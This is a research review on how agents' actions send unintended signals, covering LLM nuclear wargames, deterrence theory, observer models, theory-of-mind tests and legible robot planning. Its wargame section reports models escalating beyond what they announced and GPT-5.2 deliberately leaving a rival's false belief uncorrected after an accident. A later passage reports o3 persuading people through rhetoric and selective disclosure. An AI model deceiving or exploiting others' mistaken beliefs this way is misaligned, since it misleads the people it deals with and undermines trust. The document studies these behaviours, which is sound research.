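In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint, and then did. In one such game, it wrote that it wanted to keep "nuclear thresholds distant". Rivals concluded that they could safely escalate, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models. It had written that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it didn't change course. If GPT-5.2 held back to avoid a nuclear war, looking weak was a signal it foresaw but did not intend.

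This interpretation came partly from the models' instructions. In one scenario, Payne told both leaders that backing down would "be interpreted as strategic weakness".

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake about Claude. When Claude kept going further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately.

### Accidents that nobody explained

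Payne also built accidents into the game. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the change was an accident.

There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their rivals about them, but none did. Some identified an advantage in staying silent. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened a "'madman' window", because Claude might now believe that GPT-5.2 would escalate unpredictably. This gave GPT-5.2 a reason not to correct the false impression.

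Rivals mistook the accidents for aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But blaming the rival may be reasonable if it often does more than it announced. Suppose accidents make 10% of nuclear moves exceed what the player announced. If a player deliberately exceeds its announcements in 60% of its nuclear moves, accidents affect 10% of the other 40%, so only 4 in 64 of the moves that exceed announcements (6%) are purely accidental. If it does so deliberately in only 5% of its moves, the share is 9.5 in 14.5, or 66%. An accident is therefore the more likely explanation when the player is usually honest.

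Accidents can also mislead researchers. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an action worth 725 points and chose it, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war, worth 1,000 points. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 building a reputation for restraint and then exploiting it by announcing one action and taking another. If the match rates also count accidents as choices, the rates make the models look less truthful than they were. The 46 accidents make up 7% of all actions, which is large compared with the 10% to 24% of actions that went further than announced.

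### What does an automated move show?

In Payne's games, the model that chose the move also played the head of government. When a government uses automated weapons, observers also have to work out who or what made the decision, for example when an unmanned boat fires on a patrol ship that has come within two kilometres.

| Why the boat fired | What this shows about the government | Evidence that would support this explanation |
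|---|---|---|
| An official ordered it to | It is prepared to fight in this crisis | Other forces move at the same time |
| It followed a rule set months ago | It accepted this risk when it set the rule | Other boats fire at the same distance |
| Its sensors failed | Little about its intentions | The government quickly grounds similar boats |

A rule set in advance can still be a deliberate threat if others know about it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame in which players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. Letting a machine decide whether to fire can commit a government to its threat by removing a chance to back down. Payne mentions later experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. But the intended signal is the autonomy setting, and the machine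 may fire a particular shot when nobody wants to send a signal.

The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in RAND's wargame. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. That prediction predates today's language models, so it needs new tests.

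People can sometimes recognise a machine's error by asking whether a real attacker would behave that way. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated the warning as a false alarm. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he reasoned that a real attack would almost certainly be much larger, since a small one would invite retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. An automated system with a rule such as "retaliate against any incoming attack" would not have taken the size of the attack into account.

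### Signalling restraint

Showing that a state will hold back can be harder than showing that it will fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States may gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI. Rivals who fear for their survival might attack first to prevent this, so the United States would want to convince them that it wouldn't use the advantage to destroy them.

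Patell and Guest model this by inverting Fearon's games. State A is about to gain the advantage, and state B doesn't know whether A is restrained or aggressive. A can give up m to send a signal. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

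Sunk costs don't work in this game. Suppose the signal would prevent a war. A restrained A then ends up with −m instead of −c, so the signal is worth sending if

m < c

An aggressive A ends up with V − m instead of −c, so it would send the signal if

m < V + c

An aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would. If a state would lose 20 in a war and gain 100 by exploiting the advantage, a restrained state would sacrifice up to 20 and an aggressive one up to 120. Even a large sacrifice therefore gives B no evidence that the other state is restrained.

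Tying hands can work because A loses m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A would get V − m for exploiting the advantage and 0 for holding back, so it has no reason to exploit it if m is at least V. Both types of A can send this signal, so B still can't tell which type it faces, but it can expect either type to hold back.

It is hard to make m large enough. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries might have little power to punish a state with such an advantage. The state's intentions could also change once it had the power. Something similar happened in Payne's games, where GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Rivals who relied on its earlier restraint sometimes lost as a result.

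Patell and Guest suggest signaling with costs that a state can recover by keeping its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found in experiments that recoverable costs can improve credibility even when they are low, while sunk costs and tied hands did so when they were high. But a deposit that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

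B doesn't need complete certainty, though. In the border example, South mobilises only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 7.5%, so a signal that lowered its estimate from 9.5% to 7% would keep it from mobilising. Patell and Guest likewise think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether the advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it.

An attempt to show restraint can also send an unintended signal. Patell and Guest propose that the United States limit the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, so that Congress could oversee them more closely. They warn that a rival might take the new rules as a sign that such weapons are on the way, and speed up its own work or even attack. They consider this risk smaller than the likely benefit, because the rules would be only weak evidence of an overwhelming American advantage.

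### How much do simulations show about real crises?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. Rivals de-escalated after only 27% of 285 conditional threats.

An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that five models managed a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 options. All of them escalated at first, and they tended to get into arms races. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The models tested are now several generations old.

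Comparing models with people helps show whether the models are unusual. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each of which simulated whole teams. In the second stage, an American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia, and the players had to plan for China's response.

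GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. They were poor substitutes for a varied group of people, because simulated teams of pacifists behaved much like teams of "aggressive sociopaths".

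People in wargames can also feel pressure to escalate. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants in a set of crisis games felt this pressure even though they expected to gain little from escalating. RUSI's more recent *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that tabletop exercises and AI simulations both suggested that nuclear use was most plausible when the stakes were critical but did not threaten a state's existence. When nuclear use occurred in the AI simulations, it was usually limited.

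The rules of a game may explain much of the escalation. In Payne's games, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model could therefore have good reason to answer force with force even if it did not read its rival's move as a threat.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in several ways, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

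*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that training data is another cause, because the texts language models learn from contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. The language of the prompts could matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and investigates whether prompts in other languages encourage restraint.

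Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. But Payne thinks such simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Such calibration is difficult at the nuclear level because there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare the simulations with. Running the same model thousands of times would measure its behaviour more precisely but wouldn't remove its biases.

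League and Dawson reply that the behaviour of models matters in its own right, because governments may use them to advise on real decisions. Payne's results are useful here as evidence that a model can mistake an accident for aggression or restraint for weakness. They can't show how often a model would make these mistakes when advising in a real crisis, where people would also weigh its advice and could contact the other government.

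League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose from a menu. Such an experiment could also test how models interpret moves, by having the model estimate its rival's intentions before and after each one. Researchers could then see whether the same mobilisation looks more threatening to the model when the game rewards conquest.

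## How can an agent estimate what others infer from its actions?

To predict what others will infer from its actions, an agent needs an observer model, which is an estimate of how an observer uses those actions to form beliefs about the agent. The agent has to distinguish between its actual goal, the goal the observer attributes to it, and its own estimate of that attributed goal. An unintended signal may lead the observer to attribute the wrong goal, and the agent will notice only if its estimate follows the observer's belief instead of the agent's actual goal.

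In an example from *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018), a robot has an apple, and its colleague has an apple and a pear. The robot moves towards the back of the room, and the colleague says, "Hey, you can get this." To work out that he means the pear, the robot has to realise that he thinks it was looking for one. If it went there for another reason, it also has to recognise that he is mistaken, or it will accept help it doesn't need.

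An agent can also have difficulty knowing its own goal. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, but no explicit record of what the policy is for. Language models can describe how they would behave, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found these descriptions unreliable in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine behavioural tests, models' predictions about themselves correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking them about capable AI agents in general worked just as well (0.28).

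### What the observer can see

Suppose a robot turns right, towards an apple behind a screen. An observer who can't see behind the screen learns only that the robot turned right. To the robot, the turn seems to reveal its goal, because the robot knows about the apple.

The agent can allow for this by running the observer's inverse planning with the observer's information:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal, K)

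Here K is what the observer thinks the agent knows about its surroundings. If the observer can see both the robot and the apple, K includes the apple, and a robot that wants apples is much more likely to turn towards it than one that wants pears. If the screen hides the apple, K includes nothing about that side of the room. Both kinds of robot are then equally likely to turn right, so the observer can't tell from the turn which fruit the robot wants.

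### The PublicSelf model

Fukuchi and colleagues built this reasoning into a model called PublicSelf. They trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning to fetch either apples or pears from a field with two of each. The robot sees through a camera on its front. An observer watches from a fixed position and sees only the centre of the field, and the robot knows which part that is. PublicSelf then works in four steps:

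1. It divides the field into 175 squares and considers every way to place the fruit on them, about 227 million arrangements. At first they are all equally likely.
2. It rules out arrangements that contradict what the robot and the observer can both see. Anything that only the robot sees rules out nothing, because the observer can't tell that the robot knows it.
3. For each goal, it calculates how likely a robot with that knowledge would be to make the latest move. The robot's own policy works only with camera images, so the researchers trained a second policy that uses positions instead.
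4. It applies Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly the observer believes that the robot wants apples.

The researchers compared these estimates with people's judgements in six episodes, two of each of three types. The robot headed straight for its target in simple episodes, approached the wrong fruit first in misleading ones, and headed for something outside the observer's view in blind ones. Eleven students watched from the observer's position and moved a slider in every frame to show what they thought the robot wanted. The table describes one episode of each type.

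| What the robot did | Actual goal | What people inferred | What PublicSelf estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned, then drove straight to a visible apple | Apple | Apple | Apple, as soon as the robot drove forward |
| Approached the apples, then turned away and left the view | Pear | Apple at first, then soon not | The same, but it changed more slowly |
| Left the view, heading for an apple only it could see | Apple | Three people leaned towards pear | 50% throughout |

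The estimates correlated with people's answers at 0.90 in the simple episodes and 0.46 in the misleading ones. In a simple episode, observers soon work out the robot's actual goal, so a robot that assumed everyone knew its goal would probably have done well too. The misleading episodes are a better test because observers attribute the wrong goal to the robot for a while.

The researchers also left out two of the eleven participants, who thought a robot that started in front of an apple was more likely to want one, even though the instructions had said that starting positions were random. Real bystanders could easily make the same mistake, so the correlations may overstate how well PublicSelf would predict what bystanders infer.

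PublicSelf did worse in the misleading episodes partly because people changed their minds about what the robot knew. When it turned away from a pear, some thought it hadn't noticed the pear, whereas PublicSelf assumed it had. Suppose a robot that is looking for apples drives past a pear 95% of the time, and one that is looking for pears does so 5% of the time if it has noticed the pear. An observer who starts from even odds and sees the robot drive past becomes 95% sure that it is looking for apples. If the observer thinks there is a 40% chance the robot missed the pear, that confidence falls to 70%.

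People also seem to have doubted that the robot had a goal. It stopped or turned back and forth more often in these episodes, and some participants found it hard to choose between the two goals. PublicSelf can't represent this doubt. An answer of 50% may mean that either fruit could be the robot's goal or that the robot doesn't seem to have one, and an observer might treat the robot differently in the two cases.

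One participant in the blind episode made an inference that the robot could not have predicted, because it depended on an apple the robot had never seen. The participant could see the apple in the middle of the field, so he reasoned that the fruit out of view was more likely to be a pear. An agent therefore has to allow for the possibility that either it or the observer knows something the other doesn't.

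### Beliefs about beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) offers a general theory of how an agent can estimate what others infer from its actions. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that can't see everything and so assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. In the paper's interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agents, including what those agents believe. Its actions can change another agent's beliefs only through what that agent observes.

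In their example, two agents each choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent can open a door or listen for growls, which indicate the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is randomized for the next turn. If the other agent hears the door creak, it learns that the growls it has heard so far no longer indicate where the tiger is. The creak is an unintended signal if the agent that opened the door only wanted the prize.

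Agents in this theory can reason at different levels. The last column of the table is for the case where an agent considers ten models of the other agent at each level.

| Level | What the agent considers in the tiger game | POMDPs to solve, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the tiger is; it treats the other agent's actions as noise | 1 |
| 1 | Also what the other agent believes about the tiger | 10 |
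| 2 | Also what the other agent believes about it | 100 |
| 3 | Also what the other agent thinks it believes about the other agent | 1,000 |

With M models per level, level l requires solving about Mˡ POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve. An agent needs level 2 to estimate what others infer about its goals, so it must solve about M² of them. Higher levels help against more sophisticated agents, but at any finite level an agent may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of other agents, according to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015).

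Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation required, but these methods don't cover every case. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the environment is fully observable, which makes planning much easier but rules out cases like the apple behind the screen.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) keeps the nested beliefs, but its agent does not plan ahead by solving the interactive POMDP. People taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as red in one bin and blue in the other. Teachers may keep showing cards that fit the rule, forget those that would eliminate alternatives, and then overestimate what the learner has understood. The learner considered several models of the teacher and gave more weight to those that predicted the teacher's choices. When it detected a misunderstanding, it told the teacher which rule it thought they were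 trying to teach and which alternative was still possible.

In a study with 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards for this learner than for learners without a model of the teacher. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for both alternatives), but the lessons were not measurably shorter. The study measured the effect on teaching, and better teaching doesn't prove that the learner was right about what teachers thought it knew.

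### Do language models know how they look?

Language models can answer questions about nested beliefs without explicitly solving a POMDP. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), for example, asks models which room character A believes character B thinks A should be in. But the models answer as outside observers, whereas an agent has to work out what others believe about it while doing a task.

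*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents predict what a partner believes about them. In 160 negotiations, each agent had private priorities among five issues. Afterwards, the researchers asked each agent which issue mattered most to its partner, and which issue the partner would say mattered most to the agent. Agents identified the partner's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They correctly predicted the partner's belief about their own top priority 72.5% of the time.

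That average does not separate out the cases that matter most here, in which the partner was wrong about the agent. The agents' predictions also matched their own true top priority 69% of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that when a partner was wrong, the agent predicted the mistaken belief in only 44% to 54% of cases, depending on how the answers overlapped. In most of the remaining cases, the agent predicted that the partner had correctly identified its top priority.

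A model's own preferences also affected how well it read others. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a model with its own priorities, it identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time if their priorities matched and 51.6% if they were reversed. One model also answered all the questions for both sides, so it was predicting what a copy of itself would conclude from the same transcript. Its score of 72.5% might be lower with a different partner.

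*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a game in which an agent has to consider two observers at once. Alice and Bob share four secret words. Alice gives hints that should help Bob work out a code without revealing it to Eve, who hears the hints but doesn't know the words. After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. They found that the leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models on this and related tests. Alice also fails to use what she knows if she predicts that Eve will guess the code, because she could have given different hints.

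Other tests show a similar gap between recognising a mental state and using it to predict behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recognised what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2%, so it could use the information but often didn't unless the prompt drew attention to it.

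*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a stronger model though now well behind the best, with less help. o3 tried to persuade a simple program to choose a particular policy by revealing some facts and withholding others. When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for people. When it had to ask about them, it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 29% for people. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

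But when people took the place of the program, o3 persuaded them 51% of the time without seeing what they knew, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric. An agent can therefore get the reaction it wants without an accurate model of what the other side believes.

These tests provide little evidence about whether agents consider how they look when nobody prompts them to. Li and colleagues asked their agents directly, and *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) prompts a player to write down what its partner will think of its hint. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), evidence on whether memory and tools improve agents' understanding of others is scarce and mixed. Anthropic's view that newer models make peace because they foresee others' reactions is an inference from how conflicts ended.

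A more direct test would give an agent the same task twice and let another agent see its actions in only one of the runs. The agent should have to discover this from something like file permissions, because an instruction that mentions an observer would prompt it to consider one. If the agent never behaved differently between the two runs, it would probably not be using an observer model.

### Imagining the reaction first

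In *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps several hypotheses about what the other participants know, believe and want, each with a probability. For every action it considers, it predicts the immediate effects, then how the others will interpret them, how they will reply and what situation everyone will be in afterward. It uses these predictions to improve the action before taking it. When the real reply arrives, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it.

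In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks Bob to extend a deadline. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to see this as careful planning or as a sign that she has fallen behind. He then asks how much work is left. If he would ask this 30% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, Alice should now be 67% sure that he thinks she is behind.

Sun and colleagues tested SocialDreamer in 90 difficult social situations, with one language model as the partner and another as the judge. They compared it with a model that simply replied and with an earlier method, Foresee and Act, which imagines one possible future. They also removed some of its parts to see how much each contributed.

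| Method | Goal achievement (0 to 10) | Financial benefit (−5 to 5) | Believability (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 3.44 | 0.38 | 8.49 |
| Foresee and Act | 3.58 | 0.28 | 7.86 |
| SocialDreamer | 4.49 | −0.26 | 7.72 |
| Without updating hypotheses from replies | 4.21 | 0.06 | 7.58 |
| Also without predicting replies | 3.93 | 0.04 | 7.59 |

Predicting replies and learning from them account for slightly more than half of the improvement over replying directly. The rest remains when the model does neither, so it may come from describing the situation carefully and considering consequences.

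SocialDreamer's better results also came partly from making more concessions. In bargaining tasks, it reached a deal in 35 of 45 cases, compared with 17 for Foresee and Act, but its average goal score in completed deals was slightly lower. It did worse than direct replies in tasks where participants competed over how to divide something.

The scores don't measure whether SocialDreamer correctly predicted what its partner thought of it. An agent can do well for other reasons, as o3's success with people shows. The researchers could check the predictions by asking the partner for its beliefs after each turn and comparing its answers with SocialDreamer's hypotheses.

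### Where an observer model can come from

SocialDreamer relies on what a language model has already learned about people. A developer could instead collect human judgements, as Fukuchi and colleagues did. This measures beliefs directly, but participants who study every frame pay more attention than a passer-by would. The question also limits their answers. Participants who had to choose between apples and pears couldn't answer that the robot was broken, yet observers do sometimes suspect a fault. In the study by Luo and colleagues, some people took a car's deliberately uneven braking for a system error.

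Logs of how others responded come from real encounters and are often easy to collect, but they record behaviour, not beliefs. A pedestrian who waits may think the car won't stop, or may not want to cross yet. Logs also cover only what the agent has done before, so they are least useful for unfamiliar actions, where the agent most needs a prediction.

Simulated observers can report their beliefs before and after every action, which would exhaust real people. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) does this with language models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. It measures how an accusation changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused, so it can detect an impression the accuser never meant to give. But simulated observers have their own biases. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, the reader projected its priorities onto others. Simulated observers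 may also be too alike, as they were in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, and an agent that learned from such observers would underestimate how much people's interpretations vary.

The easiest stand-in for an observer to obtain is a copy of the agent. The developer can show the copy what the real observer saw, leave out the agent's reasons, and ask what the agent seems to want. This is more reliable than asking the agent how it would react, because models predict their own behaviour poorly. But a copy shares the agent's conventions, so it may understand an action that would confuse anyone else.

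Lupu and colleagues demonstrated this with two simple programs that identify related words, each trained on different text. When the same program played both Alice and Bob, Bob understood Alice's hints even when she chose from a wide range of loosely related ones. When different programs played the two roles and Alice could choose from more than 128 hints per secret word, most games ended in misunderstanding. Those hints would have seemed clear to Alice if she had tested them on a copy of herself.

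Using several different models as observers would reveal some of these private conventions, because the other models would disagree with the copy. Agreement would be less informative, since models trained on much of the same text may share an interpretation that the people around the agent don't have.

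## How can an agent choose actions that will be read correctly?

An agent that can estimate what observers infer from its actions can choose actions that lead them to the right conclusion. Researchers have studied this mostly with robots. Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of a pair. If its hand goes straight there, a person watching can't tell at first which cup it is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right, the goal becomes clear sooner, but the path is longer.

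Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A reach that swings out to one side can be more legible than a straight reach but less predictable, and their experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to how people write clearly when someone else has to read the result but fall back on habit in a diary.

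### Legibility, explicability and predictability on one grid

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, explain the terms using a robot that moves across a grid and can't go backwards. Suppose the robot starts at the bottom, there are three doors along the top, and the observer doesn't know which door is the robot's goal. A path up the middle fits all three doors for several steps, while an immediate step to the left makes the path legible because it points to the left-hand door.

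Now suppose the observer knows which door the robot is heading for. The robot may still take a detour because its arm sticks out and would hit a wall on the direct route. An observer who doesn't know about the arm expects the direct route, so the detour is inexplicable. Explicability measures how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given the goal.

Chakraborti and colleagues call behavior more predictable when fewer ways of finishing the task remain. If the door is three rows up and one column to the right, the robot has four shortest routes, which differ in when it turns and are all explicable. If it steps right first, only one shortest route remains, and the observer can predict every later step. Dragan and colleagues therefore use "predictable" to mean something closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues later showed that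 all three properties are special cases of one Bayesian model of the observer's beliefs.

### How far should the robot bend?

To generate legible motion, a robot needs a formula for what the observer will think partway through. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, use a form of inverse planning:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(V(start, goal) − V(now, goal))

V is the lowest cost of getting from a place to the goal. The observer therefore favours the goal toward which the robot has made the most progress since it started. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the path, with more weight on the early part.

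Suppose the cost function is path length, and the two cups are 10 units from the hand and 6 units apart. After the hand has moved 3 units straight towards the right-hand cup, it is 7 units from that cup and 7.7 from the other, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 68%. If the hand swings outwards instead, it can be 7.8 units from the right-hand cup and 9.4 from the other after the same 3 units. This raises the probability to 84% and makes the whole path only 8% longer.

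The formula leaves out the cost of the path already travelled, because it is the same for every goal and cancels out. A hand that wandered around the room before reaching a given point would therefore produce the same belief as one that went there directly. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that maximising the score can, as a result, make a path arbitrarily strange. People watching such a path may decide that the robot is broken or is reaching for neither cup. To prevent this, the researchers cap the cost of the path.

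Researchers tested seven versions of a path, ranging from a straight line to a path with a very high cap, in videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Participants stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal and scored more for an early correct answer. Across 297 responses, all paths with a cap of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the straight one. Legibility peaked at a cap of 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

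At the highest caps, people tended either to guess immediately or to wait until the end, so the researchers suspected that the middle of the path was confusing. They showed another 90 people only the first half of the path. Confidence in the right answer was higher at a cap of 40 than at 0 or 320, and people believed more strongly at 320 that the dot was heading for neither goal. The evidence that too much bending hurts comes from this follow-up, which the researchers designed after the main experiment had failed to show the effect. It is consistent with the finding that some pedestrians mistook a car's deliberately uneven braking for a fault.

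Moderate bending also seems to help when people and robots work together. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports results from a physical task suggesting that predictable and legible motion improved performance and people's trust and comfort.

### What is a clearer path worth?

Suppose a direct path costs 10 and leaves the observer at 50% on the true goal, while a bent path costs 11 and brings the observer to 90%. If the agent values the logarithm of the observer's belief b with weight w, it wants to maximise

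w × ln(b) − cost

The bend pays when w × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.5) is greater than 1, that is, when w exceeds about 1.7.

Further gains in clarity soon become hard to justify. If another bend adds 1 to the path's cost and raises the observer's belief from 90% to 99%, it is worthwhile only when w exceeds 10.5. Because of the logarithm, an equal increase in belief also counts for more when the observer is confidently wrong. Raising the belief from 5% to 9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 90%, even though at 9% the observer is still almost certainly wrong about what the agent will do.

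A developer could instead work out how much harm a misreading would do. The bend lowers the chance of a wrong guess from 50% to 10%. If the observer acts on its guess and a wrong guess leads to a collision with a penalty of L, the bend is worth taking when 0.4 × L is more than 1, so L must be more than 2.5. Unlike the formula with w, this calculation requires the developer to predict what the observer will do.

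### Planning with the observer's belief in the reward

A path is only one kind of plan. In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extended the idea to any task that a Markov decision process, the single-agent version of a Markov game, can describe. An observer-aware Markov decision process, or OAMDP, keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor and adds three things:

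- Θ, a set of types the agent might be, such as agents with different goals or abilities
- B, a function that gives the observer's assumed belief about the type after any history of states and actions
- R(s, a, b), a reward that depends on the observer's belief b as well as on the state and the action

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these rewards. B is usually the inverse-planning model, and the choice of R determines how the agent behaves. For legibility, Miura and Zilberstein subtract the distance between the observer's belief and the truth from the reward. For explicability, they add an imaginary type that acts at random and penalise the agent for resembling it. When they combined the two rewards in a maze, the agent made a smaller detour than with the legibility reward alone.

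The same framework covers actions unrelated to routes. In one example, an agent must stack blocks to spell "ARMS", and the observer thinks it might be spelling "RAMS". The most efficient plan starts by unstacking the S, which suits both words. The legible plan starts by putting the R on the A, which would be a poor start for "RAMS". In another example, the observer doubts that the agent can handle an oddly shaped block, so the agent picks the block up and puts it down again to show that it can. Without a reward for explicability, it may keep repeating this.

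Miura and Zilberstein also modelled a car approaching a crossing. To show a pedestrian that it has noticed them, the car's most legible policy is to brake at once until it stops. In a variant where the crossing is far enough from the pedestrian that the car has no need to slow down, the most legible policy is to speed up. A car gains little by accelerating if it will soon have to stop, so an observer can infer from the acceleration that it won't have to.

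Planning this way is hard because the observer's belief depends on everything the agent has done. In a maze, an ordinary planner needs only one best action for each square, but in an OAMDP the best action also depends on how the agent got there. A 20-step route with four choices per step has about a trillion possible histories. Miura and Zilberstein proved that with a Bayesian observer and a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method is fast in every case. The problem is thought to be easier than the interactive POMDP, where the agent must also account for uncertainty about the observer and for the observer's responses.

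In their tests, an exact method failed to finish two of the problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. An approximate method that samples possible futures made behaviour easier to interpret in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, use a different approximation that rounds the observer's belief to the nearest point on a regular grid. They report that one version performed about as well as sampling and, unlike sampling, came with theoretical guarantees.

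### When the observer sees only part of the route

An OAMDP assumes that the observer sees every state. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to observers who see only some states, while the agent knows exactly what the observer has seen. The extension also allows what the observer is guessing to change over time, so the agent can make its next action or position easy to predict. The extended problem remains PSPACE-complete.

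The researchers tested the method in mazes with hidden and visible squares. In the table, the penalty is lower when the simulated observer's beliefs are closer to what the agent was aiming for. Some rows also include a small penalty for moving. The last two columns give the penalty for the journey alone.

| Aim | Penalty, most efficient route | Penalty, observer-aware route | Journey cost, most efficient | Journey cost, observer-aware |
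|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, goal on the left | 4.12 | 3.59 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Legibility, goal in the middle | 3.56 | 3.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Legibility, observer misses half of what is in view | 3.26 | 3.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Explicability | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable actions | 3.41 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Predictable positions | 8.40 | 2.46 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The agent's actions became more explicable and predictable with almost no increase in journey length, probably because it could choose among routes of similar length. Improving legibility lengthened the journey more. When the goal was in the middle, reducing the legibility penalty by 13% made the journey 64% longer.

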